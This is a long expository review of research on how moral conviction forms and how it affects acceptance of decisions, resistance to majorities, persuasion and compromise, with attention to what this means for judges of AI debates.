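Bauman and Helzer cite similar findings from research on other kinds of conflict. People readily infer someone's character from very little evidence, but careful thought can lead them to a fuller explanation of that person's behaviour. In one study, people trained to consider the circumstances behind someone's behaviour became less likely to disparage other groups. In another, on Israelis and Arabs, encouraging people to believe that others can change made them more tolerant and more willing to compromise. However, Bauman and Helzer note that people may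 have little desire to think carefully about someone they consider immoral.

A person judging a long AI debate is under some mental load, so she might be quicker to think badly of a debater than she would be with more time. But unlike an ordinary citizen, she has a reason to think carefully about both sides. Nobody in these studies was in her position, so we can't tell from them whether the mental load or the reason to be careful would matter more.

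### When a fair procedure gives the wrong answer

The judge of an AI debate has to follow a procedure, which might, for example, require her to disregard any claim the other debater had no chance to answer, even if she finds it convincing. None of the studies below tested debate judges. Their participants reacted to decisions that other people had made, often on issues where they already had a strong view.

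People ordinarily care a lot about whether a procedure is fair. *Moral spillovers* (Mullen and Nadler, 2008) cites research in which people accepted unfavorable outcomes, and were more willing to obey the authorities responsible, when they thought the procedure was fair. According to Skitka and colleagues, people with a moral conviction about the right outcome instead judge the procedure by whether it produces that outcome. For example, if a court reaches a verdict they think is wrong, they conclude that the court is flawed.

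Skitka and Houston (2001) tested whether fair procedure affects how people judge an outcome, using stories about a criminal defendant who dies. Participants were sure he was guilty, sure he was innocent, or could not tell. Half of them read that vigilantes killed him before his trial, and the other half read that the state executed him after a fair trial. Participants who were sure of his guilt thought his death was fair, and those who were sure of his innocence thought it was unfair, regardless of how he died. The procedure affected ratings of the outcome only when his guilt was unclear.

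This is less alarming than it first appears, because a trial exists largely to find out whether someone is guilty, and people who already know have less use for it. Participants also rated the fairness of the death, and someone can think that a murderer got what he deserved and still want the vigilantes in prison. Finally, the researchers changed what participants believed about the defendant's guilt, assuming that moral conviction about punishing him would follow, so certainty about his guilt alone could explain the result just as well.

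In an experiment by Bauman and Skitka (2009), a group had to decide how to allocate a charitable donation, a choice that did not depend on any hidden fact a procedure could discover. The researchers gave some participants a say in the decision and denied it to others, and the charity's aims either fitted or opposed the participant's position on abortion. Participants who had a say thought the procedure was fairer, but they did not think the choice of charity was any fairer. Among those with strong moral conviction about abortion, only the charity's aims affected how fair they thought the decision was.

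So these participants could tell a fair procedure from an unfair one, but they did not judge the outcome more favorably when the procedure was fair. In the night-bus dispute, a resident might say that the council gave everyone a proper hearing and still consider its vote to close the outer line unjust.

In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the US Supreme Court upheld the states' ability to decide whether to legalize physician-assisted suicide. Skitka, Bauman and Lytle (2009) compared people's reactions to the ruling with how fair and legitimate they had considered the Court beforehand. Moral conviction about assisted suicide was the strongest predictor of whether people thought the ruling was fair and accepted it. Opponents of assisted suicide with strong moral convictions considered the ruling unfair and not binding, regardless of how legitimate they had thought the Court was. Supporters with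 strong convictions considered it fair and binding, and their earlier views of the Court also made little difference.

The effect did not depend on whether people also held their view as a religious conviction. Hanson and colleagues (2016) replicated the study after the Court struck down laws against same-sex marriage. Because these two studies concern rulings on real, bitterly contested issues, they are harder to dismiss than studies that use stories about vigilantes. But a person risks nothing by telling a researcher that a ruling isn't binding, and the studies don't show that anyone disobeyed one.

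### The missing pens

Mullen and Nadler looked for effects on behaviour. Students answered questions about abortion and, a week later, read a newspaper article about a doctor on trial for providing an unlawful late-term abortion. In some versions the trial was fair. In others the prosecutor defied an order not to speak to the press, opponents of the doctor's position filled the jury, and the judge did not let the doctor make a closing statement. The article ended with the doctor either convicted or acquitted.

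At the end of the session, the students had to return the pens they had used. The researchers had numbered each pen in ink visible only under ultraviolet light, so they could tell who kept one. They compared students who supported legal abortion with strong moral conviction (labeled "committed supporters" in the table) to everyone else. They excluded committed opponents, because they could not recruit enough of them, and two students who misremembered the verdict. This left 115 students.

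| Share who kept the pen | Doctor convicted | Doctor acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Committed supporters | 25% (3 of 12) | 0% (0 of 28) |
| Other students | 4% (1 of 28) | 15% (7 of 47) |

Mullen and Nadler report the percentages, and the counts beside them are calculated from the group sizes and test statistics in the paper. The best-known part of the result rests on very few students. After a conviction, three committed supporters kept their pens, compared with one of the other students. That difference is significant in Mullen and Nadler's chi-square test (p = .038), but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives a p-value of about .07.

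The evidence for the full pattern is somewhat stronger, because the interaction between verdict and commitment was significant (p = .018). But part of that interaction comes from the other students, who kept more pens after an acquittal than after a conviction. They had no obvious moral reason to do so, and the difference may be due to chance.

The students' opinions of the verdict are better evidence. On a scale from -3 to +3, committed supporters rated their willingness to accept the verdict at 2.07 after an acquittal and -0.58 after a conviction. The other students' ratings were 0.74 and 0.21, which did not differ significantly. But students counted as committed supporters only if they had both a firm position and strong moral conviction, so this comparison can't separate the effect of moral conviction from that of a firm position.

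Students noticed when the trial was unfair, rating the proper procedures at 0.72 and the improper ones at -1.29. Yet the procedures had no significant effect on how fair they thought the verdict was, whether they accepted it or whether they kept the pen. This was true of students with and without a moral stake in the outcome, so the experiment can't show that moral conviction weakens the influence of fair procedures. Mullen and Nadler nevertheless take the result as a sign that fair procedures may matter less to people with a moral stake.

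In a second experiment, 106 adults wrote about someone else's immoral act, a time when frustration had made them angry, or a typical Tuesday. They then tossed a coin in private, knowing that tails would let them earn extra money. In the immoral-act group, 76% reported tails, compared with 63.2% in the frustration group and 60.5% in the Tuesday group. Only the 76% was significantly above the 50% expected from honest reports. But with groups this small, 76% is not reliably different from 60.5%, so the experiment gives only weak support to the idea that thinking about wrongdoing leads people to cheat.

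Skitka and colleagues nevertheless conclude from this and other research that people tolerate almost any means, including lying and violence, of achieving an outcome they morally prefer. The studies of the Supreme Court and the charity support a narrower claim, that moral conviction leads people to judge a decision by its result and that a fair procedure does little to reconcile them to a result they think is wrong.

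### Resisting a majority

The same stubbornness can be valuable. People often go along with a majority they disagree with because they fear ridicule or exclusion, or because they are unsure and assume the others know better. Skitka and colleagues cite several studies in which people with strong moral convictions resisted this pressure, even when they had to dissent in public. In one study, the effect remained after the researchers controlled for attitude strength.

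Skitka and colleagues suggest that people with strong moral convictions resist majorities because they prefer to keep away from those who disagree, and so have little desire to learn the right answer from them. Someone who ignores a majority for that reason will do so whether the majority is wrong or knows something she doesn't.

Moral conviction may also help people resist a bad authority. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter ordered participants to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. Milgram concluded that few people can resist an authority that tells them to violate fundamental moral standards. Skitka and colleagues object that he never asked participants whether they saw the situation in moral terms. Some who obeyed may have thought of it as a matter of following instructions. Milgram's results are therefore poor evidence that people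 with moral conviction would have obeyed, though the objection doesn't show that they would have refused.

According to Skitka and colleagues, people with moral convictions don't depend on authority to tell them what is right, but they aren't inherently against it, and they support it when it delivers the outcome they want. A judge with strong moral convictions might therefore be harder to persuade by claiming that most people, or some official body, had already settled the question. She might also be less likely to follow a debate rule that favoured the side she thought was wrong. Both possibilities are extrapolations from citizens to judges, and the second matters more for a judge whose instructions tell her to compare consequences.

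## How does a practical preference turn into a moral conviction?

Most of the studies described so far measured convictions that people already held. A debater who wants to moralize a bus timetable has to create a conviction, perhaps in a listener who has never thought about buses in moral terms. Psychologists have proposed several ways this can happen. The listener may come to believe that a practice harms someone, get upset by something vivid, or connect the issue with a principle she already holds.

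### Smoking and meat

The psychologist Paul Rozin did the pioneering work on moralization in the late 1990s by studying attitudes to eating meat and smoking, which many people treat as matters of private taste. *Understanding the Process of Moralization* (Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues, 2019) describes two of his surveys. In one, vegetarians who avoided meat for moral reasons were more disgusted by the idea of eating it than those who avoided it for their health. In the other, Americans who were disgusted by smoking tended to call it immoral, and disgust predicted this judgment better than the belief that smoking causes harm. There was also some evidence that people who thought second-hand smoke was dangerous were more likely to condemn smoking.

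Second-hand smoke shows how perceived harm could moralize a taste. A man who smokes alone risks only his own health, but when he smokes in a restaurant, people may come to believe that he is injuring the waiter. According to the theory of dyadic morality, people sense harm intuitively, and an issue feels moral to the extent that harm comes to mind. The theory also offers an explanation for Rozin's results on disgust, which is that disgusting acts seem immoral largely because they also seem harmful. Schein, Ritter and Gray report three studies with this result in *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*.

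A moral shock is a vivid stimulus that arouses a strong emotion such as disgust or anger. Writers on protest movements used the term for surprising events that push people into politics, but Stockdale (2022), in *Moral Shock*, argues that events can shock us morally even when they confirm what we expected. For example, a photograph of a cleaner asleep in a bus shelter at four in the morning might shock a councillor who already knew that cleaners wait there.

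Rozin called the remaining route moral piggybacking. A person learns or experiences something that links a practice she had thought morally neutral to a principle she already holds. For example, someone who has always believed that killing is wrong starts to apply that belief to eating meat. The councillor who says that a decent city does not abandon people is inviting listeners to link the night buses to a principle they already hold. If they do, they also acquire the kind of rule that Ryan thinks makes people refuse a compromise.

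Rozin's surveys could not show that any of this happens. As Brandt, Wisneski and Skitka (2015) point out in *Moralization and the 2012 U.S. Presidential Election Campaign*, he compared people who moralized a habit with people who did not, at a single point in time. A vegetarian's disgust may have made her view a moral one, or the disgust may have developed afterwards.

### Fourteen milliseconds of disgust

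*Moralization Through Moral Shock* (Wisneski and Skitka, 2017) tested the effect of disgust with two experiments on abortion. They partly tested Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model, which holds that moral judgements come from quick feelings whose source people need not recognise. If so, disgust from any source might moralize an issue, even if the person never noticed what caused it.

Participants believed they were doing a recognition task. Six pictures and six words appeared on a screen one at a time, and participants said as quickly as they could whether each was a picture or a word. Some saw photographs of aborted fetuses. Others saw animal abuse, which was similarly bloody and harmful but unrelated to abortion. Others saw disgusting scenes without harm, such as overflowing toilets, and a control group saw everyday objects such as chairs. Each image lasted either 250 milliseconds,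 long enough to see what it was, or 14 milliseconds, which is too short. Participants then reported their moral conviction about abortion in what they thought was an unrelated study.

Only participants who consciously saw the photographs of fetuses had higher moral conviction than the control group. The other disgusting pictures had no such effect, nor did the photographs of fetuses when they flashed by too quickly to be consciously seen. The pictures did not change how important people considered their attitude, so they seem to have affected its moral basis specifically. The result was replicated in the second experiment, where disgust accounted for it statistically but anger and perceived harm did not.

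Disgusting images shown for 14 milliseconds did not lead people to moralize abortion. That result would mean little if such brief images aroused no disgust, but they apparently aroused some. In a pilot test, people who had seen them at that speed found more disgust in abstract paintings than people who had seen control images did.

Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt (2018) conclude in *Attitude Moralization* that moralization is probably neither intuitive nor rooted in perceived harm, but they warn that three studies cannot settle the matter. The evidence against intuition is stronger, because the experiments varied both the subject of the pictures and whether people could see them. The evidence against harm depends on what participants reported feeling and thinking after they saw the same photographs. A picture of an aborted fetus can both suggest harm and cause disgust, and the researchers did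 not manipulate the two separately.

Later work makes the case against harm look even weaker. For *The roles of disgust and harm perception in political attitude moralization*, Wisneski, Hanson and Morgan (2020) planned a large experiment in advance, measured each person's moral conviction more than once, and tried to induce disgust or anger. They made people angry but not disgusted, and moral conviction did not change. Because they did not induce disgust, the experiment could not test whether disgust moralizes attitudes, but the null result for anger counts against the idea that any strong moral emotion does. In unplanned analyses, perceived harm predicted later increases in moral conviction, while disgust, anger and sadness did not. This is close to the reverse of the 2017 result, and it came from researchers who had all worked with Skitka on moral conviction, including Wisneski, who had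 run the 2017 experiments with her.

*Disgust, Harm, and Morality in Politics* (Ben-Nun Bloom, 2014) reports two earlier experiments in which prompting people to think of harm or to feel disgust before they considered a political issue increased their moral conviction about it. Prompts about sadness or damaged objects did not have this effect, so unpleasantness alone was not enough.

### Six weeks of an election campaign

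The laboratory experiments measured moral conviction moments after participants saw a picture. Brandt, Wisneski and Skitka tracked moral conviction over the last weeks of the 2012 presidential race between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney. They recruited 1,513 eligible voters online in September and questioned them again shortly before the election. Participants rated their moral conviction about each candidate, and their enthusiasm, hostility and fear. They also listed up to three consequences of each candidate winning and rated how harmful or beneficial each consequence would be.

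People who felt more enthusiastic about their own candidate in September gained more moral conviction about him by the second survey, and those who felt more hostile towards the other candidate gained more moral conviction about that candidate. Across the whole sample, fear and the expected harms and benefits did not predict changes in moral conviction. Moral conviction also predicted later increases in enthusiasm and hostility, so these emotions and moral conviction may have strengthened each other.

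The study tracked real attitudes as they changed over weeks, but it has two weaknesses. Fewer than half of the participants answered the second survey, though Brandt and colleagues think this is unlikely to have distorted the relationships much. By September, participants also rated the harm of the other side winning at about 6.4 out of 7 on average, so differences in expected harm were small and had little chance to predict anything.

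The results also differed by political group, which the averages don't show. Among liberals and conservatives, those who saw little benefit in their own candidate winning tended to lose moral conviction about him, while moderates showed the opposite pattern. If this result replicates, doubts about consequences can make some people's attitudes less moralized. But very few participants gave such low ratings, so Brandt and colleagues advise caution.

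Voters in a presidential campaign have usually heard one of the candidates described as a moral danger. To study how an issue becomes moral from nearer the start, researchers needed one that most people did not already see in moral terms.

### A month of videos about meat

Feinberg and colleagues chose to study meat-eating because few Americans are vegetarians and fewer still are vegetarians for moral reasons. They expected some forces to push a person to moralize and others to pull her back, which they call the push-pull model. An upsetting video or conversation pushes her by arousing moral emotions and thoughts, while enjoyment of meat, pressure to conform and convenient justifications pull the other way. She settles somewhere in between until a new reminder starts the process again.

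The first of their three studies followed students through a psychology course whose professor often talked about animal suffering. Halfway through, the students had to write a short opinion piece on whether humans should eat meat. In the second study, 239 American meat-eaters completed seven online sessions over about a month, three of which were videos about the suffering of farm animals. The third study used the same sessions with 350 frequent meat-eaters who had said at the outset that eating meat was "not at all" immoral.

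In every study, people moralized meat-eating more when they felt emotions such as guilt, disgust and outrage about it, believed that animals suffered for it, or connected it with their own moral principles (called "piggybacking"). People who found meat tasty moralized it less. When Feinberg and colleagues entered all the measures from the third study into one model, only the emotions and piggybacking still predicted moralization. The coefficient for belief in animal suffering fell from 0.10 to 0.03, and was no longer significant, when those two measures were included. This suggests that harm still matters, but because it makes people feel guilty or reminds them of a principle.

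That comparison unfairly favors piggybacking, because the researchers measured it by asking how far the material made people think about their own morality and values, which is close to asking whether the issue is a moral one. The two sets of answers correlated at only about 0.4 when first measured together, so participants did distinguish the questions, but the measures still overlap somewhat. The moralization scale also included items on whether eating meat is wrong, so it measures condemnation of meat as well as moral conviction. A farmer who came to believe with deep moral conviction that raising cattle is good would score low on those items. The studies of abortion and the election did not mix condemnation with conviction.

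### When the appeal fails

Most of the participants in the second study did not moralize meat-eating. Feinberg and colleagues sorted them by how their scores moved over four questionnaires:

| Group | People | Average change from one questionnaire to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Moralized more | 57 | +0.41 |
| Did not change | 46 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Moralized less | 136 | -0.05 |

They interpret the last group as a case of reactance, in which people who feel pushed to think or act in some way do the opposite. Warnings about smoking, for example, have sometimes made smokers less inclined to quit. Earlier research found reactance more likely when an appeal is obvious and when complying would mean giving up a freedom people value. Videos of suffering animals are plainly meant to persuade, and viewers who accept their message have to change what they eat. In the third study, too, people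 who came to moralize the issue less outnumbered those who came to moralize it more.

The number 136 makes the evidence for reactance look stronger than it is. The decline was tiny, and no comparison group answered the same questionnaires without watching the videos. Sorting people by how their scores changed also tends to produce a group whose scores fell, even if some of the scores only fluctuate. A safer conclusion is that about three quarters of the participants had not moved in the intended direction after three sessions of disturbing videos.

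For those whose moral conviction grew, the increase was steady. These people also differed from the others beforehand. In the third study, each additional point on a five-point measure of how central being moral was to a person's self-image nearly tripled the odds of being in this group. People who based their morality more on preventing harm were also more likely to moralize. Political ideology made no detectable difference in the second or third study.

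### Recognition, then amplification

A few glimpses of a photograph strengthened people's moral conviction about abortion, but a month of videos didn't do the same for most people's views on eating meat. Skitka and colleagues propose that the results differ because people start from different places. Someone who eats meat out of taste or habit must first notice that the issue could be a moral one, which they call moral recognition. They expect that a shock alone is unlikely to be enough for this, and that it takes effort and usually requires detailed arguments about harm, repeated exposure and a chance to connect the issue with existing principles.

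Someone whose attitude is a convention or a weak moral conviction already knows that other people see the issue morally, and may know some of their reasons. Moralizing her attitude takes only moral amplification, which means strengthening a moral association that already exists. A brief, vivid shock can do this without much argument. Skitka and colleagues place abortion in this category because only 31% of Americans say it is not a moral issue.

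They also expect people to resist the two for different reasons. Pleasure should hold back recognition more than amplification, since people enjoy the things they have a taste for. Loyalty to a group and its customs should hold back amplification. Amplification also carries a greater risk of counter-moralization, in which a person who resents the appeal comes to hold the opposite position as a moral conviction.

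The proposal fits the studies well, but Skitka and colleagues devised it to explain them, so the studies cannot also test it. The studies of abortion and meat differed in far more than participants' starting attitudes. One used still pictures and the others lectures or videos, they lasted for very different lengths of time, and they measured moralization differently. The claim that participants started with a preference about meat but a more moral view of abortion also rests largely on national figures. A direct test would measure how each person sees an issue beforehand, then assign some people a quick shock and others a long argument. Skitka and colleagues say it is an open question whether recognition and amplification involve different processes.

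Other research supports parts of the proposal. *Moralizing Consent*, a recent report on field studies at university parties, reviews earlier experiments on emotion and concludes that emotion is more likely to change how strongly people moralize an issue than to turn a nonmoral issue into a moral one. In an experiment reported in *Attitude Moralization Within Polarized Contexts*, researchers measured moral conviction before and after showing people either a conflict-prone or a harmonious approach to taking action. The conflict-prone approach raised moral conviction by 0.29 points more than the harmonious one, a small effect that negative moral emotions appeared to explain. This looks like quick amplification, but the experiment used an issue on which people were already divided, so it cannot show how a pure preference becomes moral.

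A recent experiment on illness is harder to reconcile with the idea that recognition is slow, because a single description was enough to change how much people moralized a behaviour. In *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm*, participants read about someone going to a crowded festival while sick. The researchers separately varied whether the description made this seem harmful and whether it made this seem disgusting. Harm had a very large effect, accounting for about a third of the variation in how much people moralized the behaviour, and disgust had no detectable effect.

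Participants were judging a stranger's behaviour, though, and did not have to change a habit of their own. Most presumably already believed that endangering others for fun is wrong, so the description only had to show that the principle applied. Perhaps people quickly see that a principle applies when the victim is obvious and they have nothing to give up, but take longer with meat because they like it. If so, what a listener stands to lose could matter as much as whether she began with a preference or a convention.

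### What one short exchange could do

A debate may last only minutes, and the judge may hear each argument once or twice. None of these studies involved such a judge, so what follows is an inference from students, voters and meat-eaters. It concerns human judges, and an AI judge might respond very differently to a disturbing detail.

If the proposal is right, the outer night line should be fairly easy to moralize. Most people already know that cutting a service for low-paid workers can be a moral matter, even if they have never thought about this line, and the cleaner at the roadside is an obvious victim. A debater would only have to strengthen a concern the judge already partly recognises.

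Suppose instead that the council is choosing between two kinds of ticket machine. A debater who called one of them a betrayal would probably sound ridiculous. To moralize the choice, he would need a fact that links it to a principle, for instance that blind passengers cannot use the cheaper machine. Such a fact could make the question moral quickly, but without one he would have few ways to do so in a short exchange.

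The experiments on abortion also suggest that a debater could not make up for this by upsetting the judge with something unrelated. Those experiments used photographs, and a debater restricted to text may find it harder to shock anyone. Even if he does shock the judge and strengthens the judge's moral conviction, that may not help him, because the judge can feel such conviction on either side. Experiments that compare moral with practical messages test more directly whether people also change their minds.

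A judge has less reason for reactance than a meat-eater, since ruling for the debater doesn't require her to give up anything she enjoys, but she may still notice that he is pushing her. According to Skitka and colleagues, counter-moralization is most likely on issues that people already moralize a little. The night line could therefore be the easier question to moralize, but also the one on which a heavy-handed speech is more likely to turn the judge against the speaker.

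## Does arguing in moral terms persuade people and close off compromise?

A speech that moralizes the night buses could change which side a listener takes. It could also make her view a matter of moral conviction, so that she turns down a deal she would otherwise have accepted. Rabia Kodapanakkal and three co-authors tested both possibilities in the three experiments of *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* (2022). They assigned messages at random, which Ryan had not done. Moral and practical messages persuaded people about equally well, but the moral messages strengthened moral conviction and the practical ones weakened it. There is also some evidence, though less, that moral messages make people less willing to compromise.

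### Arguing against surveillance and hiring software

The first experiment (2,151 participants) was about technology that governments use to watch for crime. The second (1,590) and third (1,015) were about algorithms that companies use to choose whom to hire. The researchers chose these topics because people's attitudes to them are fairly new, although public discussion often uses moral language. All the participants were Americans on a website that pays people small sums to answer surveys.

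In the first two experiments, participants read a neutral description of the technology and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they supported it and how much their view was based on moral conviction. A week later, a control group read the same description again, while the other groups read it with added arguments against the technology and a factual example of what can go wrong. Everyone then gave both ratings again. The third experiment reused the hiring messages but skipped the first session.

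The moral message about surveillance had two versions, one focused on words such as "harm", "misuse" and "damage", and the other on intrusion and the violation of freedom. The practical message described the technology as "costly", "unfeasible" and inefficient. The moral message about hiring algorithms used words such as "immoral", "harmful" and "bias". That message focused on discrimination against applicants because of their age, gender or location, according to *Moral Gridlock?*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary for general readers.

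The table shows how much each group differed from the control group, in standard deviations. Researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Experiment and message | Support for the technology | Moral conviction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (surveillance), moral: harm | -0.44 | +0.24 |
| 1 (surveillance), moral: liberty | -0.42 | +0.16 |
| 1 (surveillance), practical | -0.43 | -0.10 |
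| 2 (hiring), moral | -0.44 | +0.22 |
| 2 (hiring), practical | -0.46 | -0.15 |
| 3 (hiring), moral | -0.78 | +0.55 |
| 3 (hiring), practical | -0.67 | -0.20 |

Every message turned people against the technology, and the moral and practical versions were about equally persuasive. A campaigner who only wanted to persuade people would therefore have had little reason to choose the moral version.

De-moralization after the practical message was marginally significant in the first experiment (p = .08) but clearly significant in the other two. About a quarter to two fifths of the gap in conviction between the moral and practical readers came from the practical message lowering conviction. Without the control group, the whole gap would have seemed to come from the moral message.

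The same hiring messages had a much larger effect in the third experiment than in the second. Participants in the second had already rated the technology a week earlier, and they may have stayed close to their first answers. This explanation is a guess, since the researchers did not set out to compare the two designs.

In the third experiment, Kodapanakkal and colleagues also asked how certain people were of their positions, and how important and central those positions were to them. The moral message raised all of these, as well as extremity, by between 0.32 and 0.55 standard deviations. The practical message made people more certain (0.20) and more extreme (0.44), but it did not significantly change importance or centrality, and it lowered moral conviction. So a practical argument can leave someone with a stronger opinion that feels less like a matter of right and wrong. This is some of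 the best evidence that moral conviction is more than strength of opinion.

The moral and practical messages also gave people different reasons. One group learned that software may discriminate, and the other that it costs too much. In the night bus example, by contrast, the two speeches relied on nearly the same facts. The experiments therefore show what happens when people hear moral reasons instead of practical ones, but they can't show how much effect moral wording would have if the facts stayed the same.

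These disputes were also not purely practical to begin with. Average moral conviction started between 4.65 and 5, above the midpoint of the seven-point scale. In Skitka and colleagues' terms, the moral messages amplified a concern that people already had. A more practical dispute, such as one over ticket machines, would be a harder test.

### Would they still make a deal?

Kodapanakkal and colleagues measured compromise only in the third experiment. For the first of three measures, participants read about two candidates for mayor who both agreed with them about the hiring algorithm. One would vote against any proposal that did not fit that shared position. The other would make concessions on it in return for gains on other issues that mattered to the participant. For the second measure, participants read about two managers who differed in the same way and said how likely they would be to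 work with each.

The third measure was a version of Delton and colleagues' bargaining game, again with real payments and an opponent on the other side of the issue. Each participant picked one of six policies, ranging from full use of the algorithm to none, and the players reached a deal only if they picked the same one. Policies closer to the other player's view gave that player a larger share of the money.

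People who read the moral message viewed the uncompromising candidate more favourably than did the control group (by 0.22 standard deviations) or people who read the practical message (by 0.16). But their support for the flexible candidate was not significantly lower.

The results for the managers were less clear. Moral readers were slightly more willing than the control group to work with the uncompromising manager (0.15, p = .049). They were also more willing than practical readers by almost the same amount (0.14), but that difference was not significant at the 5% level. Moral readers were less willing than practical readers to work with the flexible manager, and this difference (0.25) was the largest on any measure of compromise.

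In the game, moral readers conceded 0.16 standard deviations less than the control group (p = .038). If you picked one person at random from each group, the moral reader would be the one who conceded less about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Kodapanakkal and colleagues report ten comparisons across the three measures, and five were statistically significant. All five went in the direction they had predicted before collecting the data, which makes the results more credible. But three of the five had p-values between .038 and .049 and would no longer be significant after a strict correction for making ten comparisons. Together, the results suggest that a short moral message probably makes people a little less willing to compromise.

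For someone choosing between a moral and a practical version of the same case, the comparison between moral and practical readers matters most. The game does not establish that a moral message leaves people less willing to deal than a practical one. Practical readers also conceded slightly less than the control group (0.06), though that could easily be chance. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a p-value of about .2 for the remaining difference between moral and practical readers.

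Kodapanakkal and colleagues had also expected the practical message to make people more willing to compromise than the control group, but it did not do so on any of the three measures. Lowering people's moral conviction by a fifth of a standard deviation was apparently not enough. The practical message also made opinions more extreme, and Ryan found that extremity predicts refusing a deal at least as well as moral conviction does, so the two changes may have cancelled out.

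For the same reason, the experiment can't show that moral conviction made readers of the moral message less flexible. The message also raised certainty, importance and extremity, and any of these might have reduced their flexibility.

### Anger, disgust and the price

To find out why the two messages moved conviction in opposite directions, Kodapanakkal and colleagues looked for reactions that only one of the messages produced and that were also associated with moral conviction. They had no firm predictions and describe the results as exploratory.

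Anger and disgust may partly explain why the two messages had opposite effects. In both hiring experiments, people who read the moral message reported more anger and disgust than the control group, by 0.23 to 0.42 standard deviations, while people who read the practical message did not. Disgust was associated with stronger moral conviction in both experiments, but anger in only one. Fear was unrelated to moral conviction. Both messages made people think the technology was riskier, so perceived risk can't explain the difference.

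One possible explanation for de-moralization was that the practical message made people think about money. In the third experiment, people who read that message said they had thought more about how expensive the algorithm was (0.55), and people who thought about this more had less moral conviction. But the message was largely about expense, so the readers' answers may show little more than that they had read it. A better test would give people different prices for the same technology and see whether their moral conviction changed.

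An earlier study of mining hints at this. According to Kodapanakkal and colleagues, *The Interaction of Economic Rewards and Moral Convictions* found that moral conviction reduced acceptance of mining less when monetary costs were involved.

### Earlier experiments, including a null result

Morgan Marietta's *From My Cold, Dead Hands* (2008) compared what he called sacred rhetoric with pragmatic rhetoric. People exposed to sacred rhetoric reasoned in more absolute terms and, on at least two of the issues, expressed more intense attitudes. Kodapanakkal and colleagues consider the study too small and note that Marietta didn't directly measure moral conviction or compromise. He also had no control group, so the difference could have come from pragmatic rhetoric calming people down.

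In *Leaders' Use of Moral Justifications Increases Policy Support* (2015), Van Zant and Moore compared moral, ambiguous and pragmatic justifications. The moral ones won more support, but people's attitudes were about equally moralized after all three. Kodapanakkal and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Their moral messages made attitudes more moralized but had no clear advantage in persuasion.

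Kodapanakkal and colleagues suspect that Van Zant and Moore's messages were too brief to affect moral conviction. That may be right, but it is an explanation after the fact, and their own messages were also short. In each of their first two experiments, the second session took about three minutes, including the questions. An experiment that varied the length of one message would test this explanation.

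In Scott Clifford's *How Emotional Frames Moralize and Polarize Political Attitudes* (2019), emotional messages raised moral conviction compared with a control message, which supports the view that messages can moralize an issue. Participants who read messages about harm and similar moral concerns also said they would be more upset if people close to them disagreed. These results fit the idea that anger and disgust contribute to moralization, and suggest that moralizing a policy also affects how people treat each other.

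### Telling people that their opinion is moral

All these messages gave people new reasons. In three experiments described in *Making It Moral* (2016), Luttrell and his colleagues changed only what people believed about the reasons they already had.

In the second experiment, 73 students wrote down their thoughts about recycling, then received what they believed was a computer's analysis of what they had written. The researchers had decided on the results beforehand, and told a random half of the students that their thoughts reflected moral beliefs and the other half that theirs reflected practical concerns. The students then rated their attitude to recycling, read an essay against it and rated their attitude again.

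The label made no difference to how favourable the students were towards recycling before the essay. But after it, those who believed their view was a moral one had changed their minds less. The essay might have made mostly practical points, which would be more persuasive to people with the practical label, so the researchers repeated the experiment on 100 adults with an essay that used both kinds of argument. The people with the moral label again changed their minds less.

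The remaining experiment concerned a made-up plan to require final exams for graduation. Luttrell and his colleagues led some students to see their thoughts about the plan as moral, and others to link them to equality or tradition. Again, the label did not change students' opinions of the plan, but it changed how closely their willingness to sign a petition or vote followed those opinions.

Sonia Chopra, a trial consultant who replied to Luttrell's article, objected that equality and tradition can themselves be moral values. This is a fair criticism of the exam experiment, and it means the comparison may understate the moral label's effect, because some people in the other group may also have thought of their view as moral. The recycling experiments avoid this problem by using practical concerns for comparison.

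The three experiments, on recycling and an exam policy, show that a person may become harder to persuade simply by coming to believe that her view is a moral one. Unlike the studies of moral messages, they could show this because they labeled views as moral without giving any argument. With fewer than forty students in each group, they give only a rough idea of the size of the effect. They also can't support the co-author Richard Petty's claim, in Ohio State News' *To strengthen an opinion, simply say it is based on morality*, that the label can instantly strengthen nearly any belief.

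Luttrell says that telling people their views reflect their moral principles doesn't change their minds, but only commits them to what they already think. He suggests that a lawyer might use this on a jury, by telling jurors that their reactions reflect their core moral principles and so protecting those reactions from later evidence. His experiments didn't include jurors, who must follow instructions and argue with one another before they decide. But the suggestion could still be relevant to any contest in which one side speaks before the other.

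### Arguing one's own case

Researchers ran three further experiments to test whether making an argument also changes the person who makes it. They asked people to write an appeal for their own position in either moral or practical terms.

The second experiment asked 218 Australian students about a proposed limit of 20 degrees on home heating in winter. Those who wrote moral appeals did not become significantly more extreme than those who wrote practical ones (p = .16). There was an indirect link, in that people who used more moral language tended to move further towards their own side, but it did not reappear in the third experiment, which had 115 participants and was about immigration. In that experiment, people who had written moral appeals were keener to persuade others, by about 0.4 standard deviations (p = .03).

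None of the three studies had a control group, so the practical appeal may have lowered people's zeal as much as the moral appeal raised it. On this evidence, making a moral case does little to harden the speaker's own opinion, though it may make her want to spread it.

The researchers also used software to check the appeals against lists of words. Moral appeals contained more language about duties and rules, but in all three experiments they contained about as much language about consequences as the practical appeals did. If the software measured this properly, people who argue morally still talk about consequences. The councillor did this too, mentioning cleaners waiting by a dark road in the moral speech.

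### Answering a moral attack with figures

Kodapanakkal and colleagues found that moral and practical messages were equally persuasive on average, but an average can hide differences between listeners. Luttrell, Philipp-Muller and Petty looked for such a difference in *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* (2019). They measured how much people based their attitudes on moral concerns, then gave them a message opposing their position.

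The first of their two studies had 415 participants and was also about recycling. One essay, "Recycling: Harmful and Immoral", called support for recycling a grave moral transgression and claimed that fumes from recycling kill pets. The other, "Recycling: Costly and Unfeasible", argued that recycling is inefficient for most towns and that the extra trucks clog the roads. The essays were almost identical in length, and the researchers wrote them to be equally convincing overall.

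People with a strong moral basis for their attitude changed their minds more after the moral essay, while people with a weak one changed more after the practical essay. In a summary for general readers, Luttrell reports this matching effect on a second issue too, and says that for people without a moral basis, the moral arguments were no better than the practical ones and sometimes worse.

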